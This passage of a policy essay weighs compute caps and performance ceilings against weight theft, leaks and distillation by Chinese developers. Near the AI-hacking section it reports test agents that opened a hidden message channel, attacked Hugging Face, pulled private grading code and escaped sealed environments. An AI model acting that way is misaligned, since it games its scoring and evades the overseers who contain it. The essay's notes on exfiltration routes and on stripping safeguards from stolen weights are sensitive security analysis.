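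Owners could keep using models from before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They argue that governments could not stop people from using them, because developers had already published the weights of many. The draft agreement would instead limit further training of these older models to 10²³ FLOP. That limit would not cover new ways of prompting, which can improve an old model's output without changing its weights.

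The draft sets a low cap that spares existing models, and its Article VIII would stop the trailing power from catching up through research. The article prohibits or controls work that would greatly reduce the compute needed for a general-purpose model or greatly increase what such a model can do. In the formula, g falls towards 1, so the wait grows without limit.

Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the ban. If efficiency improves threefold every year, the smallest group of chips that inspectors must watch shrinks by the same factor, until a home computer is enough to train a dangerous model. A single discovery can also equal years of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. But the research that would let a trailing power match an old model while staying under the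 cap would also let everyone else train dangerous new ones, and the drafters can't remove this conflict by choosing a different threshold.

Scher and colleagues are only partly right to list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up its chance to extend the lead, but its developers would keep every model they had trained, and the draft gives other parties no access to a model without its owner's permission. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that the draft freezes the American lead. It also bans research into better AI chips and ways of making them, and China is behind in both.

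The draft does much better on legal discrimination, at least for China. China and the United States would be the first two members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. Parties could normally sell each other AI chips, so China could buy chips it cannot make. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so the United States could block them. India would start without a seat, and could repeat many of the objections its ambassador raised in Geneva in 1996.

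The articles contain little on the security of weights. Inspectors would have to protect the code, data and models they examine, and could not carry storage devices out of a training site. Scher and colleagues recommend better security at AI projects, mainly to keep models from terrorists and rogue states, but they do so in a separate list of steps that governments could take immediately. No article requires the owner of an old model to guard it, although stronger secrecy rules would also deny the model to rivals.

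An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), also sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any model above it, including existing ones. The leader would have to give up its best models. Nobody could lawfully keep a stolen copy either, so theft would not help a trailing power that obeyed the treaty.

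The parties would review the ceiling at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. A falling ceiling would preserve the leader's advantage if the treaty spared old models, but under Miotti's proposal it would mainly hold everyone at roughly the same level, apart from differences in skill and chips. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would regulate developers, for instance by requiring information security. Miotti also includes a promise to negotiate over sharing the benefits of safe AI, but does not say who would get what.

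Miotti's draft clearly answers the charge of a frozen lead better than the draft by Scher and colleagues. It resembles the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent for a limit below the current maximum, but their own draft does not require anyone to scrap anything.

Destroying model weights is harder to verify than scrapping a battleship, because inspectors cannot confirm that every copy is gone. A leader that deleted its best weights in front of inspectors could still have a copy on a drive in a safe. China would have to take the deletion on trust, or rely on inspections of large data centres to show that nobody was running the model at scale. Easy copying helps a trailing power obtain weights, but it also makes a promise to destroy them nearly worthless as evidence that they are gone.

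### A ceiling on performance instead of compute

Unlike a compute cap, a ceiling on performance would hold even when methods improve, because it would limit what a model can do. It would also apply however the owner obtained the model, so a ceiling that forbade the original would forbid a stolen copy.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit of roughly this kind on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally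 likely tokens.

OpenAI takes this measurement after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It tests the models on internal company code they have never seen. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

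*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" using perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could better monitor and understand AI behaviour, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

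A first limit near that range would be higher than the leaders have reached, so it would work like a compute cap set above the best existing model. The leaders would reach it and stop first, and the others could catch up. OpenAI has already faced a smaller version of this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", The Rupture Brief reports.

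The leaders might reach such a limit soon. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. At the newer rate, a limit 0.08 below the leader's current loss would stop the leader in about six months. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that the jump is mostly a one-off, because OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall should slow again, and the leader would take longer to reach the limit. Until it did, the trailing developers would have to catch up with a leader that was still improving.

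Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, developers reward a model for good answers, and it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Models with almost the same loss can therefore differ in capability. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A third OpenAI model, o3, has roughly the same loss and scores 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

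OpenAI's history further strengthens the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A ceiling at GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A compute cap can avoid this gap if it counts every stage of training, as the MIRI draft does.

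Pretraining loss would also be a poor test of a distilled model. Distillation usually happens after pretraining, so a model can gain a great deal of ability from it without any change in the loss that OpenAI proposes to measure. Only a ceiling based on tests of the finished model would apply equally to stolen and distilled models.

Comparing developers is difficult even when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. A loss of 0.9 at one token per word and a loss of 0.6 at one and a half tokens per word represent equally good prediction, but the second looks much closer to a limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that, but developers would still need a shared test text, because each company now uses its own private code. The shared text would have to be kept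 secret from every developer being tested, or some would train on it.

According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays provides for outside checks. Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Checks are harder between the United States and China, because an inspector can test only a model that its owner hands over. A government that had secretly stolen a model above the ceiling would have no reason to disclose it.

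## Stolen and leaked model weights

No developer or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model. But weights have leaked at least twice, and both times the source was probably someone the developer had given access.

Model weights can get out against the developer's wishes in three ways. An outsider can break into the developer's computers, an employee can take a copy, or a customer or researcher with lawful access can pass one on. Leaked weights usually end up online, where every trailing state can download them, but a spy's copy normally goes to a single government, which has good reason to keep it secret. Theft therefore helps China, which has large intelligence services, more than it helps most other trailing states. A secret theft can also mislead negotiators, who may argue over how a cap would freeze a lead that has already shrunk.

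### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take up 1.4 terabytes. A thief who had reached the file could copy it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over three hours. At 16 bits per weight, the copy would take about twelve hours.

The file's size does help the people guarding it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, noted in a report on securing model weights that the largest models already took up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A developer can also install hardware that limits how fast data leave the machines holding the weights. At 1 megabit per second, copying out the same file would take 130 days.

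A model's answers also have to leave the company's servers. A company whose models produce a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly 4 terabytes of text, nearly three times the size of the file in the example, so a limit on its total traffic would be useless. A limit on each server might work, because one server sends only a small part of the total. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would hinder customers without stopping thieves.

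A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of calculations that uses the weights. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights and harder to keep, because many engineers have to know it. The thief might also work it out from the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from a RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways of attacking a developer, including exploiting software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins. The scale sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level to match each class.

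| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary access controls and a commercial cloud provider's protections |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
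| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The top two levels differ in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the weights. The leading state hackers can mount the operations in the SL4 row more than a hundred times a year, but even the strongest states give top priority to only a handful of operations. A government that expected a treaty to lock in its rival's advantage would have a strong reason to make stealing the rival's best model one of them.

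RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. At that level, even staff with permission to use the weights could not take large amounts of data out of the room. The developer would write its own software or buy it from a very few trusted suppliers, and would accept occasional longer outages because nobody could plug in an outside device for repairs.

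The copies that answer customers' questions have to be reachable from outside, so they would not be kept on the isolated network. RAND recommended developing sealed hardware for them, similar to the devices in which banks keep encryption keys. It noted that some SL5 measures might take years to put in place. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements for AI data centres, appeared only in 2026.

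These levels are based on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. They agreed much more about amateurs and ordinary criminals, who matter least to whether a frozen lead would last.

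### What developers say about their own security

The data centre security talk *Security* pointed out that leading developers do not say publicly which of these levels they meet. The speaker added that some researchers still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, which would fail even SL2. Developers prefer to describe their security using standards they write themselves.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, partly to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard was meant for attackers such as criminal groups, and Anthropic did not promise that it would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. That month Anthropic narrowed the standard further to exclude employees who already had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. RAND's SL3 covers such employees, and its experts agreed that insiders were one of the most serious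 risks.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add protections while its competitors did not. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that preventing theft by states would take "extreme" measures, which seemed incompatible with "being a high-velocity AI development company". No other leading developer seems to have come so close to admitting that a determined state could probably take its weights.

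OpenAI has said less about which attackers it expects to stop. In August 2026 it announced that it had increased testing of its safeguards and security controls because it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The announcement shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it is not evidence that the controls would stop an attack by a state.

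Transformer listed several other lapses that year that do not inspire confidence, including badly configured test environments and OpenAI's failure to monitor its own AI agents properly. These cases are only indirect evidence, because weights may be better guarded than test environments. But a company that fails to notice its own agents attacking another firm for several days could plausibly miss a careful spy stealing its weights.

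### Two leaks and a stolen set of documents

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. The largest model had 65 billion weights. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not recall copies people had already saved. That July it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

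In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that Miqu was a compressed version of one of his company's older models. He said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it.

RAND counts the LLaMA and Miqu leaks as one certain case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. But neither leak included the leading company's best model. OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much stronger than LLaMA, less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked. Miqu came close to GPT-4 on some tests, but GPT-4 was already ten months old when Miqu appeared. The leaks gave many people useful models but did not end OpenAI's lead.

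In January 2026, in the best-known criminal case of AI espionage, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Mahmood (2026) told a committee of Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Ding had taken more than two thousand pages in 2022 and 2023. The pages included information on how Google runs its AI data centres, but the case did not involve model weights. Ding had boasted in a Chinese chat group that he knew Google's computing platform and only needed to copy and improve it.

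Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's AI policy, and wants a tougher American response to China, but he draws a useful distinction between stolen weights and stolen methods. Somebody with stolen weights can run the model immediately. Stolen methods take more work to use, but they also help to build later models. Methods are also harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a developer cannot lock them up as a single file, because they are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of them.

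Under a low cap, stealing the leader's methods would also save a trailing power the extra delay caused by outdated methods, even if none of the leader's weights were stolen or leaked.

### What the lack of a confirmed theft shows

Mahmood also told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. He cited a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an AI security consultancy. The insiders may be right, but he did not identify any stolen model in his testimony, and unnamed employees' suspicions are poor evidence of how often such thefts happen.

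The lack of a confirmed case is also poor evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years. A developer that discovered one might keep it secret to avoid worrying customers and investors, and its government might not want the thief to know what had been found. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the public didn't learn of this until 1950, after the first Soviet test.

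The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model. As a rough calculation, suppose someone at first puts the chance of such a theft at 50 per cent, and thinks that one theft in five would have become public by now. The lack of reports should then lower their estimate to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 per cent. If four thefts in five would have become public, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. RAND's interviews suggest that one in five is closer to the truth for top-priority operations.

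Chinese companies have gone to a lot of trouble to train their models on the answers of American ones, which they would have less reason to do if they had the weights. China's nuclear tests of the 1990s similarly suggested that stolen designs had not met its needs. But an intelligence service might not share a stolen model with companies, because a commercial copy could reveal the theft by answering questions too much like the original. It could keep the model for code-breaking, hacking or weapons research, and outsiders would see no change in China's public models.

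### Whether AI helps the thief or the guard

RAND wrote its report before AI models could do much hacking without human help. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and, unlike its predecessor, no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber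 Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 12 times out of 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

The test was easier than a real theft of weights in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The models also didn't have to move a terabyte of data past people watching for such a transfer. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results from a different set of tests using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

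GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards offer less reassurance against states. A foreign government normally cannot use the model without them, but one that had stolen the weights could remove them and would then have an excellent tool for stealing the next model.

AI agents can also cause trouble from inside a developer's own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for the evaluator METR, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The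 investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

Those agents were looking for clues about their scores, not for weights. But according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, five agents went on to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code. Anthropic checked its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside such environments. RAND's SL3 was designed with disloyal people in mind, but a developer that lets agents write its code and run its experiments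 also has a large number of agents with insider access. A spy who could influence one of them would not need to recruit an employee.

AI also helps defenders, because it finds flaws for the people who repair software as well as for those who attack it. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne saying that AI lets defenders find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had repaired more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also notes that the summer's escapes relied mostly on simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Ordinary good practice can prevent those.

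In the same article, another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, takes the opposite view, that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. In September 2026 attacks had not risen nearly as fast as repairs. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, although none of the weaknesses involved was new.

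Chismon is probably right about most organisations, but leading AI developers can use their best models before anyone else, including to search their own systems for flaws. They can also keep the weights in only a few places and spend heavily on protecting them. But a thief needs to succeed only once, and the developer can never get the copy back.

AI may make the biggest difference to states without first-rate hackers. If RAND was right that nobody could reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, China could probably have stolen an American model in 2024 without help from AI. A smaller state would have had much less chance. If capable AI hacking costs a few hundred dollars per attempt, more trailing states could try to steal models that a treaty forbids them to train.

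### Theft while a cap is in force

Although a compute cap makes stealing model weights more rewarding, it could also make it harder. A cap would remove part of Karnofsky's reason for not defending against theft by states, which was that the necessary measures would slow development too much. If every developer has to stop at the same ceiling, a company loses less by slowing down. The leader would also have time to build isolated data centres.

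How far theft undoes a freeze then depends on how often it succeeds. If a state has a chance p of stealing the leader's model in any one year, its chance of succeeding at least once in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

Under the low cap in the earlier example, a trailing power needs 4.2 years to match the leader's old model by permitted training. If it had a one in five chance of stealing the model each year, it would have a 61 per cent chance of doing so before then. If better security cut the yearly chance to one in twenty, the figure would fall to 19 per cent, and the trailing power would probably have to wait. The formula also assumes that the thief starts with nothing. If China already had a copy when the cap took effect, later improvements in American security would not remove it.

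## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It requires only accounts on a service that the leading company sells to the public, with no need for a break-in or a disloyal employee. In September 2026 three American security agencies called it the core of how Chinese companies develop AI. If they are right, a country that is behind can get much of the leader's capability without the weights, but only while it can still query the leader's models.

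### From questions to a trained model

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the technique in 2015 as a way to make a small, cheap model (the student) behave like a large one (the teacher). In its basic form, the student's loss on each example is

−Σ q(x) ln p(x)

where q(x) is the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer x, and p(x) is the probability the student gives it. Training lowers the loss by bringing the two sets of probabilities closer together. These probabilities are more informative than the teacher's top answer alone. If the teacher gives a photograph a 90 per cent chance of showing a dog, 9 per cent a wolf and almost nothing a lorry, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like lorries.

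Customers of a closed model usually see only its finished text. Distilling a language model now commonly means using it to write training data for another model, as Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

The developer chooses an ability it wants, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands of varied prompts that call for it. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers, and removes duplicates, refusals and bad answers. It can test a program by running it, or check a mathematical result, but it needs people or another model to judge an essay. Finally, it uses the remaining prompts and answers to further train a model it has already pretrained.

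The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by supplying tasks or grading the student's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to copy the teacher's wording.

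Distillation copies only the abilities that the distiller's questions bring out, and only as well as the distiller's own model can learn them. It yields less than stealing the weights, which gives the thief the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, though it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of training.

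### Which abilities transfer

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured some of the limits in 2023. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversation, mostly with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But standard tests of knowledge and coding showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the conversations did not cover well. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. Starting from a larger pretrained model helped much more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

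Copying works much better for reasoning that a computer can check. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared mainly with DeepSeek's R1 model. The trained model scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, not far behind R1's 79.8. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Qwen model extensive reinforcement learning without R1's answers, it reached only 47 per cent. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could copy its full written reasoning, which the developers of closed models usually hide.

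Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that distillation lets rivals extract what a developer has gained from reinforcement learning. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Fudan University, argues that frontier models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning and that distillation cannot replace the innovation behind them. DeepSeek's experiment supports Klein, since R1 learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning and the student model picked up most of that skill from examples. The Fudan commentary is more convincing about network design and efficient inference, because a model's answers do not reveal how its developer built it.

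The benefit also depends on what the distiller already has. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the gains as "very jagged". They can be massive when a laboratory has no full training process for an ability, but much distillation is only routine cleaning and rewriting of existing data.

### What American companies and agencies alleged

OpenAI told a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek's staff had disguised their traffic to collect ChatGPT's answers. On the same day, Google reported attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges, Moonshot for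 over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, and that some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek tried to get at Claude's hidden reasoning by asking it to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

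On 23 April, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with the companies and to consider ways of holding the distillers accountable. But he said that the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him calling distillation a "fragile" foundation for building AI.

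On 10 June Anthropic wrote to senators about what it called the largest distillation campaign it had seen. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that operators tied to Alibaba allegedly had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages only about 26 exchanges a day per account, which helps explain why a company struggles to spot distillers by checking accounts one at a time. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

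Anthropic gave larger figures in September, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The periods differ, so daily averages give a fairer comparison.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
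| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Unless Anthropic had simply become better at recognising the traffic, its complaint to the senators did not deter Alibaba.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). They thought the Chinese government was probably aware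 of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the government had directed them.

### Denials, and the defence of distillation

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many American companies trained their models on the output of Chinese ones. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence. The complaint is partly fair, since outsiders cannot check the account records behind the figures,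 but a general denial does not explain the traffic that Anthropic described.

Nobody in the dispute claims that all distillation is improper. Toner told the senators that large AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make the fast, cheap Flash versions of Gemini. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and most people in the field accept this if the result does not compete with the original. One example in the Fudan commentary is Stanford's Alpaca, which was trained on output from a GPT model.

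The same commentary gives a weaker example of American companies distilling Chinese models. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor admitted that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so Cursor could train them further and didn't need to imitate the model through its answers.

More than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, took a position between the two governments that summer. Their joint letter mainly opposed a ban on open-weight models. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, it also urged policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, which the companies wanted governments to handle through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". OpenAI signed a few days later, despite its complaint about DeepSeek in February. The complaint is compatible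 with the letter, because a government can act against fraudulent accounts without banning a training method.

Whether distillation counts as theft matters for sanctions and lawsuits, but it has little effect on whether a compute cap would freeze a lead. A student model that has learned to write software keeps that ability even if its developer broke a contract to train it.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

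The agencies' word "core" is stronger than the public evidence supports. They devoted the most space to DeepSeek and linked its campaign to its V3 and R1 models. But most of the American models they listed as targets, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so their answers could have improved only later versions. DeepSeek may have used older GPT models for the first versions, as OpenAI suspected.

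The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek come to 300 million tokens, assuming 2,000 tokens each. That is a tiny share of the trillions used in pretraining. A small set of excellent examples can still improve a model a great deal, as DeepSeek's own experiment showed, but only if the developer starts with a good pretrained model.

Chinese developers have shown that they can build such models. DeepSeek designed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and a sparse form of attention, which saves computation by using only part of the text at a time. DeepSeek could not have copied these designs from Claude's answers. Cursor's choice of Kimi is also modest evidence of Chinese skill, since an American company with money to spend on training thought a Chinese model was the best starting point.

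Chips have limited Chinese developers independently of their access to American models. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's V4 model was significantly late because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips before going back to Nvidia chips.

The best evidence may come from what happens when distillation becomes harder. In October Anthropic said that, in early results, its new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. The following month Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. That is a single unnamed source, but the delay is what one would expect if Z.AI had depended on American models'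 answers.

Z.AI could still release a new model without them, however. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion weights and, by the company's own account, matched models three or four times as large thanks to a new design. The agencies' claim will now be harder to test, because an American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, outsiders will struggle to tell which restriction was responsible.

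Even the accusers cannot say precisely how much distillation helps. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them. Anthropic also has a reason to stress China's dependence on distillation, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that fast Chinese progress makes them look less effective than they are. Toner thought distillation unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so closely. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, though it favours sanctions, says the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. Toner's judgement fits the evidence best. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers time and money in the later stages of training, but it cannot explain how they learned to pretrain strong models.

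### Distillation under a compute cap

Distillation would be easy to fit under most compute caps. Suppose a developer already has a model with 100 billion weights and collects 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens. Training on all of them once would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

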